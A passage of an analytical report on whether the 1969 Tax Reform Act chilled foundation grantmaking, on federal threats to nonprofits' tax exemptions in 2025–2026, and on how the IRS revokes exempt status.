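The recession and fading interest probably account for most of the fall between 1972 and 1975, but the Act left the VEP less able to cope with either. From 1970, the 25% limit restricted how much a loyal foundation could give to make up for one that left. This reading may understate the Act's effect in 1970 and 1971. If the VEP's income in Jordan's last years was far above $708,331, the Act may already have done a lot of damage by 1972.

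### What foundation leaders said

In a passage quoted by Capital Research Center, the Princeton historian Stanley Katz writes that the congressional backlash left the major foundations "ostentatiously careful about taking strong positions on matters of political contention".

Some foundation presidents complained about the law immediately. George Harrar of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote in its 1969 annual report that the law made philanthropy "a more difficult task" and subjected foundations to discriminatory taxes. He was complaining about cost and inconvenience, and he did not name any grant that his foundation would now refuse.

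In a 1998 oral history interview, Alan Pifer of the Carnegie Corporation said he had originally thought the 1969 Act caused "a wave of caution, conservatism in foundations", and that this "was true for a while", but said he would find it hard to claim that foundations were still suffering from it. He had little reason to play down the harm, since he had strongly opposed the proposal to limit foundations' lives. He had also retired in 1982, so he no longer had a grantmaker's motive to look brave. His account supports the view that foundations became more cautious for a time, though he did not say how long this lasted or which grants it affected.

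McGeorge Bundy denied that Ford had become more cautious. In his last annual message as its president, in the late 1970s, he wrote that the real danger had been that "timid trustees would misread its portent" and avoid controversy. He said this had happened less than many people feared, and at Ford "not at all". Bundy was defending his own record, and Ford had backed away from the Mexican-American Youth Organization in the months after the hearings. But in 1970, the first year under the Act, 40% of Ford's domestic programme spending still went to grants relating to African Americans. Ford had probably approved some of that money earlier, but such a large share makes it unlikely that the foundation had fully retreated from controversial grantmaking.

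### The case that the chill was exaggerated

Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, calls the 1969 hearings "little more than a speed bump" for foundations that wanted social change. Its main example is the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which in the early 1970s began paying for lawsuits that helped move tens of thousands of people out of mental institutions. The lawsuits were controversial, but the Act's lobbying rules cover legislation, not litigation, so a foundation could pay for them without risking a penalty. The example shows that one foundation still took on contentious subjects after 1969, but not how many others stopped.

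The think tank also has a reason to minimise the chill, because it uses the history to argue that calling foundation presidents before Congress is ordinary accountability. Many people who describe a severe chill want less regulation, so they have the opposite incentive.

Revisionists also argue that the Act made foundations safer by making them respectable. Bundy thought that the payout and reporting rules helped persuade Congress that no foundation was "a great loose cannon on the deck of the ship of state". The Rockefeller Foundation came round to a similar view in a 2013 book, which credits the Act with helping to restore Congress's confidence that foundations would use their wealth for charity.

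Congress's later actions fit this account fairly well. By 1981 Congress had eased the payout rule twice and halved the tax on investment income, which members would have been less likely to do if they still saw foundations as a political menace. It is harder to argue that clear rules reassured foundations about policy grants in the 1970s. Cautious trustees had good reason to be unsure for twenty years, because the regulations that settled when a foundation could support a charity that lobbied did not come until 1990.

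### Money for social movements

If the Act made foundations broadly more cautious, it should have reduced their grants to social movements. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* (Barker 2010) summarises research by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli on these grants from 1953 to 1990. They found that only three foundations funded social movements in 1953, making four grants worth $85,700 in total. Giving later grew, and they concluded that it was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", with the consumer rights movement as the one notable exception.

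If foundations mostly followed protest, their support for a movement would tend to fall when its protests did, regardless of what Congress did. Civil rights protest was less frequent in the 1970s than in the early 1960s, so a drop in civil rights grants would not by itself be evidence of fear. But growth over 37 years could hide several bad years after 1969, so the study does not rule out the temporary caution that Pifer remembered.

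Figures from decades later are evidence against a permanent chill. The Center for Effective Government's *Social Justice Grantmaking Rises, Shifts Toward Pragmatism* reports that a large sample of foundations gave almost $1.76 billion for social justice in 2002, about 11% of all the grant money in the sample. That total includes any work for structural change that would help the least well off, a far broader category than support for protest movements, so it cannot be compared with the figures from 1953.

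The number of new foundations is a poor measure of how much foundations feared government scrutiny. People created fewer large foundations in the 1970s, but the Tax Reform Act of 1969 had given them financial reasons to hold back by limiting deductions and business holdings. Those limits might have deterred donors who had no view on funding voter registration.

### A change in the kind of grant

Total giving can grow while foundations move money away from the groups most likely to cause trouble. Jenkins and several co-authors have argued that foundations did this, shifting money from protest groups to professional organisations with paid staff. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, by Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, found that giving had grown greatly after adjusting for inflation, but that more than half of it went to the top 20 recipients. A third of those had been leading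 recipients for over five decades. Just over 5% of the grants in 2000 went to alternative approaches, including environmental justice, which concerns the unequal effects of pollution on poor and minority communities.

It is hard to blame the Act for this preference, which is older. The VEP itself is an example. Robert Kennedy hoped that voter registration would draw activists away from the freedom rides, in which they challenged segregation on interstate buses, and some members of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee opposed the shift to registration for that reason. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford favoured education and research in the 1960s and shied away from direct action. By 1973 the trend was familiar enough that McCarthy and Zald's *The Trend of Social Movements in America* had "professionalization" in its subtitle.

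HistPhil's *Movement Capture and the Long Arc of the Black Freedom Struggle* (2020) offers another explanation, which is that funders were protecting their own control and would have done so without any pressure from Congress. It draws on research into the federal War on Poverty and Ford's Gray Areas programme, an urban project of the early 1960s. When poor communities demanded money and power, both public and private funders quickly cut back their support for grassroots action and turned to more conventional bodies such as community development corporations.

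The Act probably strengthened a preference that foundations already had. It required extra paperwork for grants to groups without charitable status and imposed a five-state rule on voter registration grants. Both put small, new and local organisations at a disadvantage, even when a foundation's trustees were not frightened. These rules are more likely to have caused lasting change than the memory of the hearings.

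## Threats to nonprofits' tax exemption in 2025 and 2026

Cox, Reece and Patman pressured foundations through congressional committees. In 2025 and 2026 most of the pressure came from President Trump, the Justice Department and the IRS, which could investigate nonprofits without a new law. They made many more threats than they carried out. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the IRS had revoked the exemption of any organisation that Trump or his officials had singled out. But federal prosecutors had charged a well-known charity, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), with fraud, and the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations whose targets remain unknown.

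| Date | Event | Kind | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Trump says Harvard should lose its exemption | Threat | No public revocation |
| May 2025 | House votes to raise the tax on large foundations | Bill | Senate dropped it |
| 25 September 2025 | Trump signs NSPM-7 | Order | Agencies are carrying it out |
| 4 December 2025 | Attorney general tells investigators to trace funders | Order | At least four IRS criminal investigations since |
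| By late April 2026 | Prosecutors indict the SPLC | Charge | SPLC has pleaded not guilty |
| July 2026 | House committee subpoenas three groups linked to Neville Roy Singham | Inquiry | At least two have refused to comply |
| August 2026 | Press reports a Treasury "blueprint" for revocations | Reported plan | No public revocation |
| November 2026 | Press reports a draft order to suspend exemptions | Reported plan | No sign that Trump has signed it |

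### Harvard and the foundation tax

Trump's first prominent target was Harvard University, which in April 2025 rejected his administration's demands for changes to its admissions, hiring and governance. Trump then suggested on social media that Harvard should lose its tax exemption and "be Taxed as a Political Entity", and in early May he said the government would revoke it. He objected to Harvard's diversity programmes and claimed that it had not done enough about antisemitism, according to a letter from Democratic senators on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026). Harvard replied that he had no legal basis for revoking its exemption.

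In 2026 Frank Bisignano, the chief executive of the IRS, told the same committee that the agency had "never" acted on Trump's remarks about his opponents. He had good reason to say this because acting on them could be illegal, but the lack of any public revocation is consistent with his statement.

In September 2026 the Treasury and the IRS took a more general approach, proposing to end the tax exemption of private schools and universities that offer support aimed at minority students. Tracinski (2026) objects in *Trump Is Reshaping IRS Rules to Defund Minority Programs and Empower Churches* that this would cover even student clubs and mentoring. The proposal would apply to many schools Trump has never mentioned, so it is harder to describe as a vendetta against Harvard, though Harvard could still lose its exemption under it.

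Foundations faced a more conventional threat in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have raised the rate on larger foundations' investment income: to 2.78% for those with at least $50 million in assets, 5% at $250 million and 10% at $5 billion. A foundation earning $60 million on assets of $1 billion would have owed $3 million instead of about $830,000. The Senate dropped the increase, and the law Trump signed on 4 July left the rate at 1.39%. The same law raised the tax on the richest private universities' endowment income to as much as 8%.

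The tax rate in the House's proposal depended on a foundation's size, not its grants, so a conservative foundation with $5 billion would have paid the same rate as a liberal one of that size. The tax would have left less money for every cause, but a foundation could not have lowered its rate by dropping a controversial grantee.

### The response to Charlie Kirk's killing

Pressure on funders became much more direct after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025. Vice President Vance tried to link the Ford Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations to political violence, and made clear that the government would target them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, whose donors include Ford, reported in *Philanthropy Leaders Decry Trump's Order to Investigate Liberal Groups* (2025) that the suspect had no known connection to liberal nonprofits or funders.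 Stephen Miller, then the White House deputy chief of staff, promised to "dismantle" radical left organisations that he accused of fomenting violence, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Weighing Executive Order to Label Disliked Nonprofits as 'Terrorist' Groups*.

On 22 September 2025 Trump declared Antifa, a loose label for militant anti-fascist activists, a domestic terrorist organisation. He accused it of hiding where its money came from and ordered investigations of its funders. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which extended this approach to left-wing networks more generally.

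NSPM-7 told federal investigators to look into "institutional and individual funders", and the officers and employees of organisations that sponsor or help people who commit political crimes. It ordered the IRS commissioner to make sure no exempt organisation was "directly or indirectly" financing political violence or domestic terrorism, and to refer suspected offenders to the Justice Department. It also listed beliefs that Trump said were common among the perpetrators, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility to traditional views on family and religion.

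The list is the most worrying part for funders. Millions of peaceful people hold at least one of the listed views, so the views are of little use for finding the few who pay for violence and much more useful for identifying foundations that the administration dislikes. Detectives may well learn something from what a known attacker believed, and Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump's IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026) notes that Kirk's alleged killer had put anti-fascist engravings on his bullets. The word "indirectly" adds to the problem because it could cover a foundation that supports a group whose volunteers attend a protest where a stranger throws a brick.

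On the day Trump signed NSPM-7, the New York Times reported that a senior Justice Department official had told federal prosecutors to draw up plans to investigate Open Society. Open Society's president, Binaifer Nowrojee, said its work was "peaceful and lawful" and called the accusations an attempt to silence speech. The Times also reported that research by Capital Research Center, a conservative group, had contributed to the department's reasons for pursuing Open Society.

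Michael Hartmann of that group defended the administration, telling the Chronicle that political violence was clearly rising and that officials were right to "cast a wide legal net" as long as they respected free speech and other rights. Leslie Lenkowsky, a scholar of philanthropy at Indiana University, pointed out that the government had prosecuted several nonprofits with ties to foreign terrorist groups after the September 2001 attacks. He added that the law on supporting foreign terrorists does not apply to domestic groups, which the First Amendment protects. By late November 2026, no charge against Open Society had become public.

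### Investigations under the orders

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to install allies in the criminal branch of the IRS to make it easier to pursue left-leaning groups. A senior official had drawn up a list of possible targets that included major Democratic donors, and the plan would have reduced the role of IRS lawyers in criminal cases. That December Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told law enforcement agencies to map the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and to pursue any tax crimes they found. In their letter, the senators accuse her of basing the order on the same ideological views that NSPM-7 lists.

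Nearly a year later, the New York Times obtained most of an internal IRS memo on the work that followed. About a dozen officials from the agency's criminal branch had joined an FBI-led task force. Between March and July 2026, they opened at least four criminal investigations, referred at least four tax-exempt groups to the agency's civil side for audit, and worked with nine grand juries, according to Freedom Bunker's summary. They also helped the FBI search nonprofits' annual tax returns for problems.

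The task force paid particular attention to protests at Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in Newark, New Jersey. It examined the financial records of people arrested there and of businesses it thought might be funding them. At one point it used facial recognition and tattoo databases to identify people. Some of its other work concerned serious violence, including shootings at a mosque in San Diego and at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner.

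The Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026), called the investigations the clearest sign yet that Trump had dragged the IRS into enforcing his political agenda. That may be right, but the memo alone does not establish it. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don't Know*, Times reporters saw six of the memo's eight pages, and the missing two apparently identified the four groups under criminal investigation. Without the names, nobody outside the government can tell whether agents were following evidence of a crime or targeting groups for their opinions. FIRE, a free speech group that strongly criticises NSPM-7, concedes in *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* that some of the cases may involve actual crimes.

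An IRS spokesman said the agency's criminal branch had worked with the FBI and others to investigate people and organisations that "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence". The operation is small for a branch that employs roughly 3,000 people. Between May 2025 and March 2026, its agents spent more than 353,000 hours helping with immigration enforcement and anti-crime surges in Washington and Memphis, far more than a dozen people could have worked in five months. But even a few agents can subpoena the bank records of a foundation under investigation.

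Officials also discussed a faster audit process for revoking the tax exemption of groups whose leaders had been indicted. Under such a process, donors could have lost their deductions for gifts to a charity before its leaders were tried. IRS lawyers questioned whether the process was legally sound, and the agency had not adopted it. The lawyers' doubts seem to have slowed the administration down.

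### The charges against the SPLC

The SPLC, a civil rights organisation in Alabama, tracks extremist groups. Conservatives have long complained that it also labels mainstream organisations on the right as extremist. Federal prosecutors charged it with 11 counts of wire fraud, bank fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. They allege that it deceived its donors and its banks by using shell accounts to pay insiders in the hate groups it had promised to dismantle, according to CBS News' *Southern Poverty Law Center alleges DOJ is treating star witness*. The SPLC has pleaded not guilty, as has its former executive Heidi Beirich, whom prosecutors charged later.

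The case against the SPLC is about fraud, so a conviction would not need to rest on the group's opinions. The history of the case still gives some grounds for suspicion about the prosecution. According to the SPLC's lawyers, investigators interviewed a key informant in 2022, closed the case without charges, and revived it in 2025. The lawyers say the informant has since met the government more than 20 times and has suggested charges.

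On 7 August 2026, a federal judge denied the SPLC's motion to dismiss the charges as vindictive, finding that the group had not shown the necessary animus, according to Law360's *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*. Defendants rarely win such motions, so the ruling is only modest evidence that the prosecution is legitimate. It does not rule out that the SPLC's politics influenced the decision to reopen the case. The charges may deter other nonprofits whatever a jury decides.

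Prosecutors may also be pursuing individual donors. According to The Grayzone's *Facing subpoenas, pro-Palestine activists refuse to testify in Fergie fishing expedition*, Spain has detained a donor to pro-Palestinian causes at the request of the United States, which is seeking his extradition and accuses him of laundering money for Hamas. The Grayzone openly sympathizes with him, so its account is weak evidence about the strength of the case.

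### The reported Treasury blueprint

On 27 August 2026 the New York Post reported that people close to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were drafting a "blueprint" for stripping left-wing nonprofits of their 501(c)(3) status. It named Open Society, the SPLC and the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group. *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit* (Franey, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, who described the plan as part of a crackdown on "bogus" charities. Possible penalties ranged from fines to revocation.

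The Post calculated that the three organisations would have owed about $165 million in federal income tax for 2024 at the corporate rate. The Soros network would have owed $163.6 million of that, CAIR's chapters together about $860,000, and the SPLC roughly $354,000. Because the SPLC depends on donations, the tax would be a small part of the damage from losing its exemption.

The Post also reported that officials wanted to finish much of the crackdown before the midterm elections in November. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock responded in a letter to Bessent and Bisignano on 2 September, arguing that an organisation's right to an exemption cannot depend on whether officials can finish their work by election day. They asked for the blueprint, the names of the officials who wrote it, and whether anyone at the Treasury or the White House had broken the law against seeking audits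 of particular taxpayers. Because Bessent had once been chief investment officer of Soros's investment firm, they also asked what safeguards governed his part in any decision about Open Society.

The senators reminded the administration of 2013, when Republicans accused the IRS of mistreating conservative groups that applied for exemption. Republican leaders insisted then that politics must never influence tax administration. The comparison is fair, although in September 2026 the blueprint was still an anonymous report. The election passed without a public revocation, perhaps because the ordinary process can take years.

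On 6 November The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had spent months on an executive order under section 501(p) of the tax code, which suspends the tax exemption of organisations that the government designates as supporting terrorism. According to the Journal's account, quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations*, the IRS normally has to carry out a detailed audit and give formal notice before revoking an exemption, and the organisation can go to court. Designation suspends the exemption at once, and the organisation cannot challenge the suspension on tax grounds. It would probably have to sue to show that it had no terrorist links.

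According to the Journal, officials had been reviewing nonprofits' bank records to decide which groups the order should cover. The more serious problem is that the same officials would also decide the case, and a group would get a hearing only after losing its exemption. The UnPopulist complains that officials had chosen the punishment before identifying the culprits, which is a little unfair, since they ought to look at the evidence before naming anyone.

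A White House spokesperson called talk of the order speculative, according to UA.News' *US considers order against nonprofit organizations*. In April the White House had said it wasn't considering such an order. On the day the Journal's story appeared, Trump named Miller his chief of staff. Miller's promotion makes the order somewhat more likely, because he was the main architect of NSPM-7 and had asked officials in late 2025 why they hadn't investigated more nonprofits.

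CAIR is an obvious candidate for federal designation as a terrorist organisation. Texas and Florida have designated it as one, which it disputes in court. The federal government had not done so when Trump said on 16 November that CAIR was "another one that we are watching", according to The Rio Times' *Trump Eyes Wider Brotherhood Terror Listing* (2026).

### Congress and the Singham network

Republicans in Congress opened many inquiries of their own. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations Tracker* lists more than two dozen letters, reports and subpoenas affecting nonprofits between mid-March and mid-May 2026. Their subjects included abortion, climate litigation, gender medicine and campus antisemitism. Most were letters, which an organisation can lawfully decline to answer. But the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) group it accused of hiding who had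 paid for Democratic messaging online.

The inquiry that most resembled the earlier ones was the Ways and Means Committee's investigation of Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold his software company for about $785 million in 2017 and now lives in Shanghai. The committee, which also held the 1969 hearings, suspects that the left-wing groups he has funded in the United States serve the Chinese Communist Party.

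The committee wrote to three of the groups in 2025 and again in May 2026, then subpoenaed all three that July. They were The People's Forum, an activist centre in New York; BreakThrough News, a media outlet; and Tricontinental, a Marxist research institute. Sundaram (2026) reports in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* that the committee wanted the Forum's contracts with foreign entities, its correspondence with Singham, and information about its donors and grantees. Jason Smith, the committee's Republican chairman, said the documents would help show how Chinese influence operations may have exploited American tax law. The Forum's director, Manolo De Los Santos, called the subpoena part of a "wholesale political attack on free speech" aimed at Trump's opponents.

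On 13 October, Smith gave the groups a week to hand over the records and warned that the committee might otherwise question 21 people under oath. Arthur Zhang reports in The Epoch Times on the funding that interested the committee. Singham's donor-advised fund gave The People's Forum over $22 million between 2017 and 2022, and Tricontinental over $16 million. BreakThrough News received about $1.1 million in 2022 and 2023. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, complained that by the time such money arrives, "the original donor's name has been stripped away three or four times".

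The Forum and BreakThrough News refused. BreakThrough News said that forcing journalists to testify to obtain documents was "coercive retaliation", according to The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat*. The groups' lawyers pointed out that Singham is an American citizen, and both groups said they remained open to narrower requests, according to Fox News, as cited in Vlădescu's *ONG asociate miliardarului marxist Singham sfidează Congresul* (2026). By late November there was no public sign that the depositions had taken place.

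The committee has a better-defined question than Reece did, because bank records can show whether money came from a foreign government. LaHood's complaint about hidden donors is also reasonable, and Congress could address it with a disclosure rule for everyone. The evidence of Chinese control is much weaker. Singham has attended at least one Communist Party propaganda forum and has had business ties to Chinese media ventures. That shows sympathy and some shared interests, but an American may lawfully spend his own money promoting views that the Chinese government likes.

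Smith's threat to question journalists also went further than his interest in finances required, since a treasurer could have explained the finances without any reporter having to testify about her work. The committee said it was investigating who controlled the organisations, which might justify some questions to senior editors.

In September Smith and John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, also asked the IRS to investigate the wider Singham network. Later that month Ways and Means urged the IRS to revoke the tax exemption of the Middle East Children's Alliance over alleged ties to a Palestinian terrorist organisation (Mizell, 2026, *House Republicans press IRS to strip Middle East Children's Alliance*).

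### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 22 November they had at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The day after the election, Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* put the party and its allies at 54 Senate seats.

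From January 2027 Democrats will therefore chair every House committee and control its subpoenas. Smith will lose the chairmanship of Ways and Means, and his subpoenas to the Singham groups will lapse when the current Congress ends. A Democratic chairman could issue new ones, since some Democrats also worry about Chinese influence, but is unlikely to continue the inquiry in the same form. Democrats are already pursuing other investigations. NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* describes one into companies connected with the president's son, led by Jamie Raskin, who is likely to chair the Judiciary Committee.

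Democrats could also investigate the officials conducting the investigations. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, is likely to become its chairman and could then try to subpoena the blueprint he asked for in September. The prospect of having to explain their choice of targets under oath might deter some officials.

The new majorities will have much less power over what the administration does next. Trump still controls the Justice Department and the Treasury, and a law limiting his use of either would need his signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which Democrats don't have. The SPLC prosecution and the IRS's criminal investigations can continue no matter which party controls the House. Trump could still sign the section 501(p) order, and losing Congress gives his officials another reason to prefer methods that don't need its help.

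## How a charity can lose its tax exemption

A president can threaten a charity's tax exemption in a social media post, but the IRS normally has to complete an audit and offer an internal appeal before revoking it, and the charity can then go to court. This procedure helps explain why none of the threats of 2025 and 2026 had led to a publicly known revocation by late November 2026.

Small groups usually lose their exemption because they fail to file annual returns. The IRS automatically revokes the status of any organisation that doesn't file for three years in a row, according to Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026). The Council on Foundations' *Losing Tax-Exempt Status* (2025) describes revocation after an audit as "extremely rare".

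### From the audit to the final letter

The IRS may start with a compliance check, a voluntary review of a charity's filings, as Marquez (2026) explains in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*. In an audit, examiners go through the charity's books and question its officers and staff. The charity's annual return can prompt an audit, as can information from "any other source", a phrase broad enough to include a newspaper article or a letter from a congressman. An audit can end with no change, a written warning, a negotiated agreement or a proposal to revoke the exemption. The IRS can also reclassify a public charity as a private foundation, which would bring it under the 1969 rules.

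| Stage | Time limit | Can donors deduct new gifts? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | None fixed | Yes |
| Proposed revocation | 30 days to protest | Yes |
| Internal appeal | None fixed | Yes |
| Final letter | 90 days to sue | Not safely, once the IRS announces the revocation |
| Court | None fixed | Small gifts are protected even if the charity loses |

The letter proposing revocation explains the examiners' reasons. The charity can ask to meet the examiners' manager. Its protest then goes to the IRS's Office of Appeals, which is separate from the examiners. According to guidance from the IRS (2017), appeal conferences are informal, with no sworn testimony, and most disputes can be settled there. A charity may have no right to this appeal, one of its main protections, if the IRS thinks delay would harm the government's interests, for example when the charity is accused of fraud.

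A contested case can take years. The IRS generally wants at least 365 days left to assess tax when a case reaches Appeals, which suggests that it does not expect a quick result. In the most famous case, the IRS warned Bob Jones University in 1970, revoked its exemption in 1976 and won in the Supreme Court in 1983.

### Review in court, and what donors risk

Taxpayers generally can't ask a court to block a tax in advance. Section 7428 of the tax code makes an exception for organisations that lose their tax-exempt status, as Blum, Rizek and Dawson (2025) explain in *The High Stakes of Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Status Revocation*. These organisations can sue in the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but only after using every appeal available inside the IRS.

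The choice of court can matter because the Tax Court can hear new evidence and make its own findings of fact, while the Washington district court has no rule expressly allowing a charity to add to the IRS's file. A charity that considers the file one-sided therefore has a reason to prefer the Tax Court.

Donors cannot sue to challenge a revocation. If the charity sues in time and loses, the law protects gifts made between the announcement of the revocation and the court's first ruling against the charity. This protection is capped at $1,000 per individual donor, counting a married couple as one, according to Tax Notes' *Declaratory judgments relating to status and classification of organizations under section 501(c)(3)*. Gifts from other exempt charities have no cap. Anyone responsible for the conduct that led to the revocation gets no protection.

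Suppose a donor in the top tax bracket gives the charity $50,000 while the case is in court. If the charity loses, the donor can't deduct $49,000 of that, which could add about $17,000 to the donor's tax bill. The rule protects people who send $100 a year but is of little use to the donors a large charity most needs to keep.

Revocation is not normally retroactive, although the IRS can backdate it if, for example, the charity misstated important facts or operated very differently from how it said it would. A charity that loses its exemption can stop the offending activity and apply again, merge with another charity, or keep operating as a taxable organization. Bob Jones University operated without an exemption for decades before regaining it in 2017.

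### The grounds for revocation

Most of the grounds for revoking a charity's tax exemption concern conduct, such as campaigning for candidates, lobbying too much or serving private interests. Wyden and Warnock pointed out in their letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website that holding unpopular views is not one of the grounds.

Illegal activity is a more flexible ground for revocation. A charity must operate exclusively for charitable purposes, so the IRS can argue that a group with a substantial illegal purpose does not qualify. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 201712014* (2017), the appeals office upheld the revocation of an unnamed charity's exemption over its spending, its civil disobedience and its fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity takes in money for projects that have no exemption of their own. The letter is dated December 2016, so the IRS was using this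 ground before Trump first took office.

Mintz is concerned about a new student loan forgiveness rule that excludes people who work for organisations with a "substantial illegal purpose". The rule's examples include helping people break immigration law and a pattern of aiding illegal discrimination. If the IRS read charity law the same way, it could act against groups whose work it has long accepted as charitable, though it would still have to show illegal activity in each case.

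The other ground that worries foundations is acting against a fundamental public policy. In *Bob Jones University v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that an institution that does this loses its claim to exemption. The university banned interracial dating and marriage among its students, and a second school in the case, in Goldsboro, North Carolina, refused to admit Black students.

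This test is narrow because the justices required the policy to be beyond doubt. They relied on decades in which all three branches of government had acted against racial discrimination in education, including through the Court's own desegregation rulings, the Civil Rights Act and presidential orders. A policy that one president announces and the next could reverse falls far short of that standard. If it were enough, every change of administration would put a different set of charities at risk.

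The administration's best argument would be that programmes favouring minority applicants are themselves racial discrimination, especially since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. This argument might work against a scholarship that excludes applicants by race, but it is much weaker against a mentoring scheme open to everyone, and hopeless against climate research. Even so, the IRS has put the public policy doctrine on its list of planned guidance, according to Mintz.

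Religious conservatives also have reason to fear the test, because a later administration could use it against organisations that oppose same-sex marriage. A Republican bill in the House, H.R. 9722, would make the IRS disregard beliefs about marriage, sexuality and gender when deciding whether an organisation has a religious purpose, according to GCN's *Four Bills, One Direction*.

### Terrorist designations and H.R. 9495

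None of these steps applies under section 501(p), which the administration has reportedly considered using. Congress added it in 2003 for groups that the government designates as terrorist under immigration or sanctions law. Nonprofit Brief, citing a review by the lawyer Jeffrey Tenenbaum, says the provision has affected roughly ten organisations in two decades. A designated group usually also has its American assets frozen, which harms it more than losing the exemption.

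H.R. 9495 would have allowed a similar suspension without designating the charity itself as terrorist. The Treasury secretary could have suspended the exemption of any group found to have given material support to a designated terrorist organisation in the previous three years. The group would have had 90 days to rebut the finding or try to recover the money, and it could have appealed within the IRS and gone to court. But the Treasury could have withheld its reasons on national security grounds, which would have made the finding very hard to rebut.

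The bill's supporters argued that taxpayers should not subsidise groups that help terrorists, which few people would dispute. But material support for terrorists is already a serious crime, and if the government prosecutes a charity for it, it has to prove the case to a jury. The bill would have let one official impose a penalty on weaker evidence. Officials might also have used this penalty more readily than a full designation, because it was milder.

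The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 184 in November 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. A later Senate bill, S. 3554, would also let the government designate "terrorist supporting" organisations and rely on classified evidence that those organisations might not see, according to congress.wiki.

### Two earlier scandals

The IRS has chosen targets for their politics before. In 1969, under pressure from the Nixon White House and a Senate subcommittee, it created a secret unit that became known as the Special Service Staff. The unit kept files on about 8,600 people and 2,900 organisations, many of them because of their politics rather than any sign of unpaid tax. Tom Huston, a White House aide, wrote in 1970 that the IRS could do to such groups by administrative action what the government could not do in court. Donald Alexander closed the unit in 1973, soon after he became IRS commissioner.

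In 2013 TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, reported on its review of more than 600 applications for exemption. It found that the agency had picked out Tea Party and other groups by their names or policy positions, had asked some applicants for information it did not need, and had left some cases open for three years. A later review found that IRS staff had also looked for words associated with the left, such as "progressive" and "Occupy". The Justice Department blamed mismanagement and charged nobody, but the IRS apologised to conservative groups in a 2017 settlement.

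By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications it had set aside for possible political campaigning and had denied none. Another 28 applicants had withdrawn. Some may have withdrawn for reasons unrelated to the review, but an agency can cause applicants to give up without denying any applications.

The IRS was doing very little about political activity by groups that were already exempt. Between 2010 and 2014, it did not audit a single 501(c)(4) group because of a complaint about improper politics, according to a Senate investigation described by TIGTA (2025). In 2015 the agency gave such complaints to panels of three managers chosen at random under the IRS's *Political Activities Referral Committee* (2015), which makes it harder for an official to pick a sympathetic panel.

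### Legal limits on political pressure

Since 1998, section 7217 of the tax code has banned presidents, vice presidents, their staffs and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The ban covers indirect requests too, and anyone who wilfully breaks it can go to prison for up to five years. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

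The statute has some large gaps, as the text in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code* shows. It does not cover members of Congress or the attorney general. It applies only to requests about particular taxpayers, so a president can probably order the IRS to look for a whole category of offender, as Trump did in NSPM-7. It also gives a targeted charity no right to sue, which leaves enforcement to prosecutors who work for the president.

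Other protections exist mainly in the IRS's internal manual, which the IRS can rewrite without asking Congress or the public. The manual forbids the agency's criminal branch from opening a case because of someone's political affiliation, according to an article on Mondaq by the agency's former national fraud counsel.

House Democrats Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell introduced the PROOF Act on 3 September 2026 to put protections for audited nonprofits into law, according to Doggett's *Doggett and Sewell Introduce PROOF Act* (2026). PRIA's summary of the bill, *PROOF Act*, says the IRS would have to tell a nonprofit in advance which years and issues it was examining, justify each request for documents, and allow at least 30 days for a reply. If a request broke these rules, the IRS could not use it to support a decision against the group.

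The bill would apply to audits begun after 31 December 2024, including those opened since Trump returned to office. It would not change the grounds for revocation or apply to criminal investigations. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Trump could veto a new version.

The First Amendment is a stronger protection because neither the IRS nor Congress can repeal it. In 1958 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required veterans to sign a loyalty oath to get a property tax exemption, reasoning that denying an exemption because of someone's speech penalises the speech. Officials also may not use an otherwise lawful power to retaliate against people for their views. Motive is hard to prove, since a charity usually has to show that the government would have left it alone if it had said something else. Trump's public attacks on his targets could help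 them prove it.

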